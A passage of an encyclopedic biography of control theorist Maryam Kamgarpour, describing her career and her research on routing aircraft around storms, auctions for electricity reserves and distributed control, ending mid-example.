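# Maryam Kamgarpour: career and research in control, from Berkeley to EPFL

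## Education, university posts, honours and public statements on AI

Maryam Kamgarpour is a control theorist and an associate professor of mechanical engineering at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), where she leads the Systems Control and Multiagent Optimization Research laboratory (SYCAMORE). Control theory is the mathematics of choosing inputs to a changing system, such as an aircraft or a power grid, so that it behaves as intended. Kamgarpour has worked on aircraft and power grids, and later on algorithms that must learn by trial and error without causing damage.

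In a control problem, the state, x, is whatever one needs to know about the system now, such as an aircraft's position, speed and heading. The input, u, is what the controller can change. A law of motion, x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), determines the next state, and the designer looks for a policy, u = π(x), which is a rule that picks the input in each state. If the future also depends on chance, as with weather or wind power, the law includes a random term and the system is stochastic. A hybrid system combines continuous motion with jumps between discrete modes, such as an aircraft's climbing, cruising and turning. A power grid is both stochastic and hybrid, according to the project description on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of funded research. The layout of the network takes discrete values, voltages and frequencies vary continuously, and the weather makes the supply from renewable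 sources uncertain.

In her technical work, Kamgarpour usually uses "safety" to mean satisfying constraints, which are conditions that a solution must meet, such as staying clear of a storm. This is narrower than the everyday sense of the word, since a flight plan that avoids the storm counts as safe even if the flight arrives very late. Nobody can forecast a storm exactly, so the designer may have to settle for a plan that stays clear with a probability of, say, at least 95 per cent.

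Reinforcement learning takes away something else, the known law of motion. It means learning a policy by trial, guided by a numerical reward. To add constraints, researchers often use a constrained Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step decisions under chance in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. The learner looks for the policy that solves

maximise E[r(0) + r(1) + r(2) + …] subject to E[c(0) + c(1) + c(2) + …] ≤ b,

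where E is the average over chance, r(t) is the reward at step t, c(t) is a cost such as time spent close to a hazard, and b is the most of that cost the designer will accept.

Large systems rarely have a single controller. In distributed control, several local controllers each see only part of the system but serve a common aim. Companies bidding in an electricity market have no common aim, and researchers usually predict their behaviour by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing only their own. If Jᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) is the cost to participant i of choosing aᵢ while the others choose a₋ᵢ, then a* is an equilibrium when Jᵢ(aᵢ*, a₋ᵢ*) ≤ Jᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ*) for every participant and every alternative aᵢ. In the abstract of a talk at the University of Washington, Kamgarpour asked whether participants who have only local information can learn to reach an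 equilibrium. An equilibrium is stable, but it need not be good for the group. Mechanism design addresses this by setting rules, such as those of an auction, so that self-interested participants produce a good outcome.

### Education and posts

Kamgarpour was born in Iran in 1982, moved to Canada at 15 and went to high school in Vancouver. In *Science is an incredibly attractive career path*, an EPFL profile from about 2022 (she had joined EPFL the previous autumn), she recalled that boys and girls in Iran studied the same subjects in separate classes, and that nobody in an all-girls class treated science or mathematics as a subject for boys. She said she had never faced a barrier to a career in engineering.

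Kamgarpour earned a Bachelor of Applied Science in systems design engineering from the University of Waterloo in 2005. She earned a master's degree in 2007 and a doctorate in control systems in 2011 from the University of California, Berkeley, with a doctoral thesis on planning flight paths around storms and other aircraft. These dates come from her author biography in Rey, Zhang, Merkli and colleagues' *Strengthening the Group* (2017), a paper she co-wrote on electricity reserves.

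From Berkeley, Kamgarpour went to ETH Zurich, at first in a research position. By November 2017, according to a biography from that month, she was an assistant professor in its Automatic Control Laboratory. John Lygeros, who works on hybrid and stochastic systems, had headed the laboratory since 2009. He and Kamgarpour wrote *Nash and Wardrop equilibria in aggregative games with coupling constraints* (2017) with three co-authors. Her biography in that paper lists her research subjects as safety verification and optimal control, with applications to air traffic and power grids.

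She then returned to Vancouver as an assistant professor in the Department of Electrical and Computer Engineering at the University of British Columbia (UBC). In its welcome note, UBC quoted her as happy to return to her "high school city". The note is undated, but it lists a paper from the eleventh issue of a 2019 journal volume, so she probably arrived around the end of that year or later. UBC also made her a faculty affiliate of its Institute of Applied Mathematics. By then her listed topics had shifted to include safe optimisation and learning, equilibria in games and mechanism design, alongside the older subject of stochastic control.

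Kamgarpour's posts at ETH Zurich and the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver overlapped before she joined EPFL in Lausanne. The ETH Board, which governs ETH Zurich and EPFL and appoints their professors, lists her as an assistant professor at UBC and ETH Zurich at the same time in *22 new professors appointed at ETH Zurich and EPFL* (2021). A European research grant hosted in Zurich ran until 2021, which may be why she kept the Zurich post.

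At its meeting of 22 and 23 September 2021, the Board appointed her tenure-track assistant professor of mechanical engineering at EPFL. It described her field as control for "secure, reliable cyber-physical systems", which are physical equipment controlled by software, and listed smart grids, transport networks and robotics as applications. She started that autumn. She told EPFL for its profile that her reasons for joining included the institute's reputation and administrative support that would leave her free to concentrate on research.

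She became an associate professor in late 2025. In its announcement, EPFL (2025) described her research as theory for "trustworthy automation" and added two applications to the earlier list, air traffic control and teams of robots for assembly and construction. Her doctorate had been on air traffic, and the publication list in EPFL's *Maryam Kamgarpour* includes papers on aircraft trajectories with the aerospace engineer Manuel Soler from 2018 to 2024.

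On the same list, Luca Furieri and Yang Zheng appear repeatedly as her co-authors on distributed control, and Orcun Karaca on auctions and electricity markets. Tatiana Tatarenko has written with her since at least 2018 on how players in a game can learn an equilibrium. Between 2019 and 2022, she wrote a number of papers on learning in games and learning under constraints with Andreas Krause, a machine-learning researcher at ETH Zurich. Most were also co-written with Pier Giuseppe Sessa or Ilnura Usmanova, and several appeared at machine-learning conferences rather than control ones.

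### Honours and grants

Kamgarpour received her first honours, NASA's High Potential Individual Award and Excellence in Publication Award, in 2010, a year before she finished her doctorate. EPFL links both awards to her doctoral research on flight paths.

In 2016 she won a Starting Grant from the European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's funder of basic research. The grant funded her proposed project, CONENE, from 2016 to 2021. The project aimed to develop provably safe control algorithms for power grids that rely increasingly on weather-dependent energy sources.

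"Sparsity Invariance for Convex Design of Distributed Controllers", by Furieri, Zheng, Antonis Papachristodoulou and Kamgarpour, won the 2022 outstanding paper award of the journal *IEEE Transactions on Control of Network Systems*. The paper is about designing controllers that each have information about only part of a system. The IEEE Control Systems Society presents at most one such award a year, and gave none in 2020. It judges papers on originality, potential impact on the foundations of network systems, importance in applications, and clarity.

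Kamgarpour won the 2024 European Control Award, which goes to one young researcher for outstanding contributions to systems and control. Winners must have spent a major part of their career in Europe and be working there when nominated, according to the European Control Association's *European Control Award*. A committee independent of the association's members chooses the winner, and the association's council approves the choice. Luterbacher (2024), in *Maryam Kamgarpour wins European Control Award*, reported a modest prize of EUR 3,000 before the ceremony in Stockholm that June. The earlier winners are a better measure of the award's standing in the field than the money. They include Papachristodoulou (2015), Kamgarpour's co-author on the prize-winning paper, and Florian Dörfler (2020) and Melanie Zeilinger (2023), both of ETH Zurich.

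She is also a Fellow of ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, a network of machine-learning researchers who elect their fellows. In control, her own field, she is an associate editor of *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control*, according to EPFL's *Professor Maryam Kamgarpour*.

Kamgarpour's most recent award, and the largest for which a figure is available, is an ERC Consolidator Grant for 2026 to 2031. Consolidator Grants support mid-career researchers of any nationality and in any field. EPFL (2025) reported that the ERC funded 349 of the 3,121 proposals in the round, or about one in nine. The grants total EUR 728 million, roughly EUR 2 million per project over five years. The success rate covers all disciplines, so the rate among engineers may have differed. The European Research Council's *ERC Consolidator Grants 2025 List of Principal Investigators* (2025)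 gives the title of Kamgarpour's project as "Control for Safety-Constrained Interactive Systems", or CONCISE. The project is about control where several decision-makers affect one another and constraints must hold. Four other EPFL researchers won grants in the same round, including Olga Fink, who received her EPFL appointment at the same 2021 Board meeting as Kamgarpour.

### Teaching and public statements on AI

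Kamgarpour's fullest public remarks on AI are in the EPFL profile from around 2022, when she was about to start teaching a new introductory class on the subject to Bachelor's students. She said that AI "permeates every part of our lives, including how we learn", and that students should appreciate its power and ask when it really helps and where it is best employed. She also asked who is driving the changes, suggesting "Corporations?", and whether society wants algorithms to care for its youngest and oldest members.

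She meant these questions for students and did not answer them herself. The one about care, which began "Do we really want", suggests some doubt, but she proposed no rule about where algorithms belong. Her attitude to robots in the same profile is similar. "I don't advocate robots just for robots' sake," she said, explaining that she is interested first in how they function and only then in what the technology might be good for. She also wanted engineering students to have values to guide their work as well as a strong technical foundation.

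The class appears to be "Foundations of artificial intelligence", a mechanical engineering course that EPFL now lists under her name. The course description in EPFL's *Maryam Kamgarpour* is wholly technical. Students learn the basic theory behind machine learning and the tools for applying it to engineering problems. The description does not mention the questions about care and corporations, though they may come up in the lectures. Her other listed course, "Multiagent decision-making and control", is closer to her research. Students learn to model decision problems with several participants as games, in static or changing environments, and to use mathematical theory and algorithms to analyse the interactions and predict their outcomes.

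Her later talks deal with technical problems. On 12 November 2025 she spoke at the Newton Institute in Cambridge on *Learning equilibria in games with bandit feedback* (Kamgarpour, 2025). The abstract begins with energy and transport networks in which many autonomous decision-makers interact, often with only partial information about each other's costs and actions. "Bandit feedback" is an extreme case in which a participant learns the cost of its own action but not what the alternatives would have cost. She has also given a talk under this title in a seminar series at KTH, the technical university in Stockholm. Neither the profile nor the abstracts of these talks discuss AI regulation or the risk of human extinction from AI, and her questions about care and corporations do not imply a position on either.

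Kamgarpour's official EPFL page has a short list, headed "Reflections", of things she finds valuable and wants to share. She introduces it with a remark by the philosopher Bertrand Russell that a good teacher must want to pass on what he himself believes to be of value. The list includes "The Tyranny of Now", an article in *The New Atlantis* about the effect of modern communication technologies on cultural and intellectual life, and an essay on school studies by the philosopher Simone Weil. Kamgarpour writes that the essay's view of research as a way of nurturing attention matches her own experience.

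## Doctoral work at Berkeley on routing aircraft around storms

A pilot whose planned route runs into a thunderstorm has to fly around or over it, which usually takes extra time and fuel. *Robust Aircraft Trajectory Planning under Uncertain Convective Environments with Optimal Control* (2019), which Kamgarpour co-wrote with González-Arribas, Soler and colleagues, reports that weather added about 6.5 million minutes of delay to European flights in 2017, or 0.61 minutes per flight, not counting knock-on delays to later flights. In her 2011 doctoral thesis, "Optimal control of hybrid systems in air traffic applications", Kamgarpour had looked for ways to compute detours that keep the aircraft out of the storm and burn as little fuel as possible, using only manoeuvres that air traffic controllers already use.

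The restriction to familiar manoeuvres makes this a hybrid problem. Without it, the optimal path might be a curve along which speed, heading and altitude all change at once, which no controller could read out over the radio. Controllers use a few standard instructions, which Tomlin (2015), in *Hybrid Systems in Human-Centered Automation*, listed as flying at minimum, average or maximum speed, holding, taking a detour or a shortcut, and changing altitude. Her group could not get data from working controllers, so it collected data from Contrails, a phone game in which players direct simulated air traffic. The players' manoeuvres fell into clusters, as one would expect if people steer traffic with a few standard moves. This is only modest support for the model, since players are not controllers and the game's design may favour certain moves.

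Claire Tomlin, of Berkeley's electrical engineering and computer science department, and J. Karl Hedrick supervised the thesis, according to Neurotree's *Maryam Kamgarpour, Ph.D*. Neurotree is a user-edited database of academic family trees and isn't fully reliable; it lists Kamgarpour's area as bioorthogonal chemistry. However, papers that Tomlin and Kamgarpour wrote together in those years also suggest that Tomlin was her supervisor. Tomlin had written her own 1998 Berkeley thesis on hybrid control of air traffic management under S. Shankar Sastry, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Claire Jennifer Tomlin*. Sastry later worked on the algorithm that Kamgarpour applied to storms.

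### Aircraft as switched systems

The model is a switched system, a hybrid system in which the designer decides when to change mode and which mode comes next. Each mode q has its own law of motion,

dx/dt = f_q(x, u),

where x is the aircraft's state and u the continuous input. In one mode the aircraft might hold its speed while u sets the rate of turn. In another it might hold its heading while u sets the thrust.

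A flight plan then consists of a sequence of modes, the times at which the aircraft switches between them, and the input within each. The designer wants the plan with the lowest cost

J = ∫ L(x(t), u(t)) dt + φ(x(T)),

where the integral runs from the start of the flight to its end at time T. The running cost L can be the rate of fuel burn, and the final cost φ can be a charge for ending up away from the destination. The storm enters as a constraint, h(x(t)) ≤ 0, that must hold at every moment. For a round storm of radius R, h is R minus the aircraft's distance from the centre, so it turns positive as soon as the aircraft crosses the edge.

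Finding good switching times and inputs is fairly routine, because a computer can change them slightly, check whether the result improves and, if so, continue in that direction. A sequence of modes can't be adjusted gradually in this way, since there is nothing halfway between "turn" and "climb". Trying every sequence is also impractical, because even four modes in ten slots give more than a million sequences, each with its own optimisation problem.

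### The two-stage algorithm

Gonzalez, Vasudevan, Kamgarpour, Tomlin, Sastry and Ruzena Bajcsy proposed a way around this in *A descent algorithm for the optimal control of constrained nonlinear switched dynamical systems* (2010). Their algorithm alternates between two stages. *Hybrid Optimal Control for Aircraft Trajectory Design with a Variable Sequence of Modes* (2011) applies the same scheme to aircraft.

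Stage 1 keeps the sequence of modes fixed and finds the best switching times and inputs for it. The awkward part is that moving a switching time moves the point at which the law of motion jumps. The remedy is to make the switching times part of the state. Let a new clock, τ, give every mode exactly one unit of time, however long it really lasts. In the i-th mode, which runs from time tᵢ₋₁ to tᵢ, the equations become

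dx/dτ = (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) f_q(x, u) and dtᵢ/dτ = 0.

If the aircraft turns for 100 seconds and then flies straight for 900, the jump comes at τ = 1. If it turns for 150 seconds instead, the jump still comes at τ = 1, and only the multiplier in front of f changes, from 100 to 150. The second equation keeps each switching time constant during the flight, so only its initial value can be chosen. The result is an ordinary optimal control problem with a few extra state variables, which standard software can solve.

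Stage 2 looks for a better sequence. It takes the plan from stage 1 and asks what would happen if the aircraft spent a very short time λ in some other mode m, with input v, around time t. To first order the cost changes by

λ · ( p(t)·[f_m(x, v) − f_q(x, u)] + L(x, v) − L(x, u) ).

Here p(t) measures how much the remaining cost would rise with a small change in each part of the state at time t. The first term is the effect of leaving the old path, and the other two are the difference in running cost during the insertion. If the bracket equals −0.2, for example, ten seconds in the new mode should save about 2 units of cost. The same calculation for h shows whether the insertion would push the aircraft into the storm. When an insertion lowers the cost without breaking a constraint, the algorithm adds the new mode to the sequence and returns to stage 1, which can lengthen the brief insertion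 to a useful duration. The algorithm stops when no single insertion helps.

In a follow-up that December, Gonzalez, Vasudevan and colleagues (2010) revised the algorithm so that it can start from a plan that breaks a constraint. This helps when the only available plan is the original route through the storm. The revised algorithm can also penalize each change of mode, which suits air traffic control because each change is another instruction for a controller to give and a pilot to follow.

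The final plan can still be worse than the best one available. Suppose two new modes together would save fuel, but either alone would waste it. Stage 2 considers one insertion at a time, so it rejects both and stops. In *Consistent Approximations for the Optimal Control of Constrained Switched Systems*, Vasudevan, Gonzalez and colleagues (2012) criticised their own earlier method because limiting the changes to single insertions may create local minima, plans that no small change improves even though a better plan exists. They also found the method slow, because each candidate insertion needs a separate optimisation.

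Their replacement method, from a paper Kamgarpour did not co-author, lets the aircraft be in a blend of modes, say 70 per cent turning and 30 per cent climbing. The blend can vary smoothly, so the computer can follow a slope to improve the plan. A final step converts the blend into a sequence of pure modes. The method is guaranteed only to converge to a plan that meets a necessary condition for optimality, but in four simulated problems it was faster than a commercial solver and found better plans.

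### Two simulated flights

*Hybrid Optimal Control for Aircraft Trajectory Design with a Variable Sequence of Modes* tests the algorithm on two short stretches of flight, where the aircraft must reduce fuel use while avoiding hazardous weather. The algorithm can only improve on the sequence of modes it starts from, so a poor first guess leaves more fuel to save. The savings therefore do not indicate how much fuel an airline would save compared with what its pilots and controllers do now. Both tests were also simple simulations, with one aircraft and a stationary storm.

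In 2010, Kamgarpour wrote with Dadok and Tomlin about planning flights under changing and uncertain weather. *Modeling and Optimization of Terminal Airspace and Aircraft Arrival Subject To Weather Uncertainties* (Kamgarpour, Zhang and Tomlin, August 2011) takes a similar two-level approach to airports, where a change in the weather can force a change of runways. The upper level uses the forecast and expected traffic to choose the sequence of runway configurations, and the lower level determines when to switch between them.

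### Several aircraft in one sector

When there are two aircraft, each is a moving obstacle for the other. *Multiphase mixed-integer optimal control framework for aircraft conflict avoidance* (2012) addresses this problem, taking wind forecasts and hazardous weather into account, and includes two case studies with the Airbus 320. The method treats the choice of modes as a mixed-integer problem, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Such problems can become very slow to solve as they grow.

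In *A Hybrid Optimal Control Approach to Fuel Efficient Aircraft Conflict Avoidance* (2016), Soler, Kamgarpour and colleagues wanted a method that could handle a whole air traffic sector. Lygeros, by then Kamgarpour's colleague at ETH Zurich, was a co-author. The modes are instructions a controller would give to keep aircraft apart, such as to change speed or turn. Each mode has a function of time that equals 1 when the mode is on and 0 when it is off. The method first lets these functions take values in between, much as in the blending approach, and then adds a penalty to push them back towards 0 or 1. A penalty such as d(1 − d), where d is the function's value, would do this because it is zero at 0 and 1 and largest at one half. The problem then has no whole-number unknowns, so the method passes it to a standard nonlinear solver.

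Soler and colleagues tested the method on seven aircraft in one sector, with 21 pairs to keep apart, and found minimum-fuel paths without conflicts. The 2011 cases had been limited to a single aircraft. The method removed that limit without inserting modes one by one.

### Storms that move unpredictably

Kamgarpour's work on uncertain storms brought together two collaborations. In 2011 she, Summers, Tomlin and Lygeros published a method for reaching a target while avoiding obstacles that move at random. *Optimal Aircraft Trajectory Planning in the Presence of Stochastic Convective Weather Cells* (González-Arribas, Hentzen and colleagues, 2017) compared that method with one based on optimal control. The 2017 paper was a collaboration between researchers at ETH Zurich and in Soler's department at the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid.

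Their storm is an ellipse taken from a 2009 forecast for an area near Florida. Each minute its centre moves by the forecast amount plus a random error, and its orientation is random too. The aircraft flies at 220 metres per second and, in the first method, can go straight, turn left or turn right. That method maximises the probability of reaching the target within 30 minutes without first entering the storm. It works backwards from the last minute. If V(k, x) is the best achievable probability from position and heading x at minute k, then V is 1 inside the target and elsewhere

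V(k, x) = P(x is clear of the storm at minute k) · max over u of E[V(k+1, next x)].

The result is a policy that sets the aircraft's turns according to its current position, rather than a fixed route. The result also includes a map of all the starting points from which the aircraft can arrive safely with at least 95 per cent probability.

The second method computes a single route that minimises T + w ∫ p(x(t), t) dt, where T is the arrival time and p is the probability that the storm covers the aircraft's position at time t. The integral is the expected number of seconds inside the storm, and w is the weight the designer gives each of those seconds. The method estimates p by averaging over 20 randomly generated storm paths.

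The single route took 527 seconds to fly and the policy 540 on average. This comparison is not quite fair, since the policy maximises safety within a 30-minute limit and does not try to minimise flight time. The difference in computing time is much more informative. The single route took about 40 seconds to compute, while the policy took 700 seconds on a coarse grid of positions and headings and eight hours on a fine one with only about eight times as many points. González-Arribas and colleagues concluded that the policy method was, for the time being, useful only for analysis.

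In *On Maximizing Safety in Stochastic Aircraft Trajectory Planning with Uncertain Thunderstorm Development* (2018), Hentzen, Kamgarpour and colleagues again maximised the probability of reaching a waypoint safely, this time with a storm model fitted to forecast data.

In their 2019 paper, González-Arribas and colleagues develop the single-route method. They accept that a policy performs better in principle, because it can use information that arrives during the flight. But they prefer a fixed route partly because a controller handling many aircraft in bad weather needs to know where each one is going.

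For this version the group used satellite data that track storms over Europe every 15 minutes, and compared past forecasts with what the storms then did. The fitted random error grows quickly, reaching a standard deviation of about 22 km in each direction after 15 minutes. The model scored about 0.95 on a standard measure of how well it separated stormy from clear points, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the group points out that many points were easy, with no storm forecast and none appearing. The model often misses storms that have only just formed.

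They then simulated one airliner crossing a real group of storms over the Atlantic on 16 November 2017. Like the two-stage algorithm, this method could stop at a local minimum, because a gap between two storms and a path around them can each be better than any similar route. They therefore started the computation from 3,400 random initial routes. Only 4.4 per cent led to the best route found, while 64.4 per cent led to another that was worse overall by the equivalent of 12 kg of fuel. That second route used less fuel but kept the aircraft longer in areas where storms were likely. Most runs took under 30 seconds of processor time, and because they are independent, many computers could share them.

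The storms in this model move but do not grow or decay, and the model still includes only one aircraft. Alberto Olivares, a co-author of the 2011 storm paper, later addressed both limitations in work without Kamgarpour. *Model Predictive Control Approach to Storm Avoidance for Multiple Aircraft* (Seenivasan, Olivares and Staffetti, 2019) plans paths for several aircraft on converging arrival routes, around storm cells that change size as they move.

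## Research at ETH Zurich on power grids and electricity markets

At ETH Zurich, Kamgarpour's main subject became the power grid, where the weather is again a source of uncertainty. Grids store little electricity, so supply has to match demand at every moment, and the frequency of the current shifts when it does not. Owners of gas and coal plants can schedule output a day ahead, but the output of wind and solar farms depends on the weather. The grid operator has to cover any gap between forecast and actual output with reserves. These are power plants or large consumers that are paid to be ready to change their output or consumption at short notice.

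For CONENE, the project funded by her ERC Starting Grant, Kamgarpour proposed to study stochastic hybrid systems, an extension of the framework she had used for aircraft. According to the project's objective on CORDIS, she planned to express the grid's stability and efficiency as safety and optimal control problems for these systems. The algorithms would have to handle large networks, and she would test them on grid simulators.

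The project's results were rather different from its proposal. In her final report, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4*, Kamgarpour divided them into electricity markets and distributed control, and the word "hybrid" appears only in the project's title. None of the 29 publications listed in CORDIS's *Control of Large-scale Stochastic Hybrid Systems for Stability of Power Grid* has "hybrid" in its title. She called the work "perfectly aligned" with the project's goals, which is reasonable if the goal was a stable and efficient grid. The proposal had also mentioned electricity markets, but as a source of uncertainty that a controller must withstand. In the published work, the bidders are companies that respond to how the operator pays them, so a better payment rule can change what they do.

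### Auctions for reserve power

Swissgrid, the Swiss grid operator, buys reserves in weekly and daily auctions. *Exploring the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism for Electricity Markets* (Sessa, Walton and Kamgarpour, 2016) described how these worked at the time. Each bidder offered an amount of power at a price, and Swissgrid accepted the cheapest combination of offers that kept the probability of a shortfall below 0.2 per cent. It paid each winner its own bid, which gave companies good reason to bid above their costs. Because Swissgrid was choosing among inflated bids, it may not have selected the plants with the lowest costs.

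Pier Giuseppe Sessa, then a student at ETH Zurich, and his co-authors examined an alternative, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule. The operator still accepts the offers with the lowest total cost, but it pays winner i

pᵢ = bᵢ + J₋ᵢ − J,

where bᵢ is the winner's bid, J is the lowest total cost with all the bids, and J₋ᵢ is the lowest total cost without bidder i. The winner receives its bid plus whatever its participation saves the operator.

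The attraction of this rule is that nobody can gain by lying alone. J consists of i's own bid and the cost of the other accepted offers, so bᵢ cancels out and the payment is J₋ᵢ minus the cost of the others. After i's true cost, its profit is

J₋ᵢ − (cost of the other accepted offers + i's true cost).

Bidder i cannot affect J₋ᵢ, so it wants the term in brackets to be as small as possible. The operator minimises exactly that term if i bids its true cost.

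An invented example shows where the rule goes wrong. The operator needs two units of power. A offers both together for 10, and B and C offer one each for 4. B and C win, with offers totaling 8. Without B, the operator would have had to buy from A for 10, so B receives its offer of 4 plus the 2 it saves the operator, a total of 6. C receives the same. The operator pays 12, although A would have supplied both units for 10.

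Now let B's and C's true costs be 6 each. If everyone bids truthfully, A wins and receives 10 + 12 − 10 = 12. But if B and C agree to bid 1 each, they win and receive 1 + 10 − 2 = 9 each. Each makes a profit of 3, and the operator pays 18 instead of 12. Neither could profit this way alone, because if B bid 1 while C still bid 6, B would receive only 4 and make a loss.

B and C could even be a single company bidding under two names, a trick known as shill bidding. Sessa and his co-authors gave an example in which one plant offers 800 megawatts for 40,000 Swiss francs and another offers the same amount for 50,000. The first wins and receives 50,000. If four newcomers then offer 200 megawatts each for nothing, they win, and the operator must pay each of them 40,000 francs, or 160,000 in all.

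*Designing Coalition-Proof Reverse Auctions over Continuous Goods* (Karaca, Sessa and colleagues, 2017) gives narrow conditions under which the VCG rule resists such manipulation. Each extra megawatt from a bidder must cost at least as much as the one before, which excludes all-or-nothing offers like A's and plants with start-up costs. The limits on what the operator can buy must also form a polymatroid (roughly, a structure with diminishing returns), and those of a real transmission network usually do not. Orcun Karaca, whose 2020 ETH Zurich thesis was *On the theory and applications of mechanism design and coalitional games*, therefore looked for a different payment rule.

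### Core-selecting payments

The core is the set of outcomes that no group of participants could improve on by making a separate deal. In the first version of the example, the VCG payments are outside the core. B and C receive a total of 12, so the operator and A could agree on a price of 11 and both be better off. For the outcome to be in the core, B and C must together receive no more than 10.

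In *Core-Selecting Mechanisms in Electricity Markets* (2018), Karaca and Kamgarpour proposed paying bidders the highest total that the core allows, divided so that the payments are as close as possible to the VCG ones. B and C would then receive 5 each. This cap on the total also makes their collusion unprofitable. If each has a true cost of 6 but bids 1, each still receives 5 and loses 1.

In return, the operator gives up the guarantee that bidding honestly is always a bidder's best strategy. Suppose again that B's true cost is 4. If it bids honestly, it receives 5. If it bids 5 while C still bids 4, B receives 5.50 and C receives 4.50, so B gains 0.50 by exaggerating. By bidding just under 6, B can raise its payment almost to 6, but above 6 it loses the sale to A. Its gain is therefore limited to 1, the difference between its VCG payment and its core payment under honest bids. Karaca and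 Kamgarpour proved that this difference is the limit for any bidder under any core-selecting rule, and that their version minimises the sum of these possible gains. A bidder would also need to know everyone else's bids to find its most profitable false bid.

The protection against collusion is also partial. It covers groups of bidders who would have lost with honest bids, and it prevents a company that bids under several names from earning more than it would by bidding honestly under the VCG rule. No payment rule can stop all the bidders from raising their prices together.

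Many electricity markets already use another method, which sets a price per megawatt at each point in the network. Karaca and Kamgarpour proved that this method is also core-selecting, but it works only with simplified costs and network equations. In their example of a five-node network with more realistic equations, no fixed price per megawatt could both make the largest generator willing to supply its share and keep its payment in the core. A price it would accept would have paid it $13,087, but no core outcome could pay it more than its VCG payment of $12,772. Core payments still exist in such cases, but two companies may receive different prices for the same product. Bidders may object to this, and it may be illegal in some places.

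Karaca and Kamgarpour also recalculated a real Swissgrid auction from 2014 with 67 bidders. For the same bids, Swissgrid would have paid 2.293 million francs under its own pay-as-bid rule, 2.437 million under the core-selecting rule and 2.529 million under VCG. The lower total does not show that pay-as-bid is the cheapest rule, because the companies knew that Swissgrid would pay what they asked. Their bids presumably included a profit margin, and they might well have bid less under another rule. The more useful comparison is between the other two rules, where the core-selecting rule saves 92,000 francs, or 3.6 per cent, over VCG. If the bids were honest, this saving also equals the sum of what each bidder could gain under the core-selecting rule by lying while the others bid honestly.

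The core imposes a condition for every possible group of bidders, and 67 bidders can form 2⁶⁷ groups. The algorithm starts with provisional payments, finds the group with the strongest objection and adds only that group's condition, which avoids checking every group. It needed four conditions and took about 11 minutes, barely longer than the VCG calculation.

### Pooling Europe's reserves

When Karaca, Delikaraoglou and colleagues wrote *Enabling inter-area reserve exchange through stable benefit allocation mechanisms* (2019), European countries had joined their day-ahead electricity markets but still bought reserves separately. A country can use reserves from abroad only if the cross-border line has spare capacity, and capacity kept free for reserves cannot carry ordinary trade. Most operators kept none free, though a fixed 15 per cent was set aside on the Skagerrak link between Denmark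 and Norway.

The best share changes with demand and the weather, so the group used a model to set it before each round of auctions. The model predicts how the reserve and day-ahead markets will respond to a given share, adds the average cost of balancing the grid across several wind scenarios, and searches for the share with the lowest total. Stefanos Delikaraoglou had developed it earlier with another co-author.

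In an example with three areas, pooling cut the expected cost from €17,871 to €13,238, or 25.9 per cent. Without pooling, one of the two wind scenarios led to power cuts, because congested lines kept the available reserves from reaching the customers who needed them. The model charges €1,000 for each megawatt-hour of unmet demand. The best plan set aside only 5.9 per cent of one link's capacity for reserves and none on the other. In a larger test network with six areas and ten wind scenarios, the cost fell from €89,696 to €87,595, or 2.3 per cent. As in the smaller example, almost all of the saving came from avoiding power cuts.

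The smaller figure is the better guide, since a network with three areas and two scenarios can exaggerate the importance of a single power cut. Both comparisons also favour pooling because the unpooled areas cannot help each other at all in real time, while the pooled areas coordinate perfectly. Kamgarpour wrote in the final report that the project had quantified the benefits of pooling all of Europe's reserve markets, but these two savings come from test networks. Karaca and colleagues cite a Europe-wide estimate of €1.7 billion to €3.8 billion over ten years, from a 2016 study for the European Commission.

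Their main contribution was a way to divide the savings so that no group of countries would prefer a separate agreement. In the three-area example, area 2 lies between the other two. All three together save €4,633, while areas 1 and 2 could save €4,461 alone, so area 3 adds only about €173. The Shapley value, a common formula for fair division, gives each area the average of what it adds across every order in which the areas could join. Area 3 would get about €195, more than it adds to the other two, so areas 1 and 2 would do better without it.

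The researchers' method picks a division in the core if there is one. Otherwise, it minimises the largest gain any group could make by leaving. In a variant of the example with no division in the core, that gain was €925, compared with €2,752 under the Shapley value. On the six-area network, the method took about two and a half minutes or less, while the Shapley value took 21 minutes.

A central calculation of this kind needs forecasts and generators' bids that national operators may not want to reveal. In *A market-based approach for enabling inter-area reserve exchange*, Karaca, Delikaraoglou and Kamgarpour (2021) proposed another auction, in which operators submit only the value they place on each possible share of their own links. This auction is harder to design because two neighbours must accept the same share of the link between them. The payments should also add up to zero, since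 no outside buyer can cover a deficit.

VCG payments do not generally add up to zero. In a small example with three areas, they also gave two of the areas a strong reason to make a separate deal, which would have raised their joint gain from €0.622 to €0.996. The replacement rule balances the budget and comes as close to the core as possible. When the same two areas overstated their values fivefold, their joint gain rose from €0.622 to €1.679 under VCG, but only from €0.872 to €0.996 under the new rule. As in the reserve auctions, the new rule may let an area acting alone gain a little by lying.

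### Controllers that see only part of the system

Even when the regional controllers in a large grid share an aim, each may have only local measurements, because of distance, privacy or the cost of a reliable communication network. In *Sparsity Invariance for Convex Design of Distributed Controllers*, Furieri, Zheng and colleagues (2019) looked for the best controllers under such limits. This paper won the 2022 prize. CORDIS lists the published version, with the same title and authors, in the journal that gives the award.

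The controllers can be written as one matrix K, in which the entry kᵢⱼ is how strongly controller i reacts to measurement j. If controller 1 does not receive measurement 2, k₁₂ must be zero. A matrix with many zeros is called sparse.

The design problem is hard because it is not convex. In a convex problem, any weighted average of two permissible designs is also permissible, and its objective value is no higher than the same weighted average of theirs. A computer can then improve a design step by step without getting stuck at a local minimum, which can happen when planning routes around storms. The zeros in K do not by themselves make the problem nonconvex, since the average of two matrices with a zero in the same place also has a zero there. But the average of two controllers that each keep the system stable may make it unstable.

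Engineers have a standard remedy for this when every controller sees everything. They write

K = YX⁻¹, with X = I + GY,

where I is the identity matrix and G describes how the controllers' inputs affect the measurements. In terms of Y and X, stability and cost become convex. Unfortunately, the zeros in K now depend on Y and X together, and that condition is not convex.

A small invented example makes this concrete. It uses ordinary numbers, whereas the entries in a real problem are functions that describe responses over time. The rows of each matrix are separated by semicolons. Let G = [0 1; 0 0], so that controller 2's input affects measurement 1 and nothing else happens. Controller 1 cannot see measurement 2. Two permissible designs are

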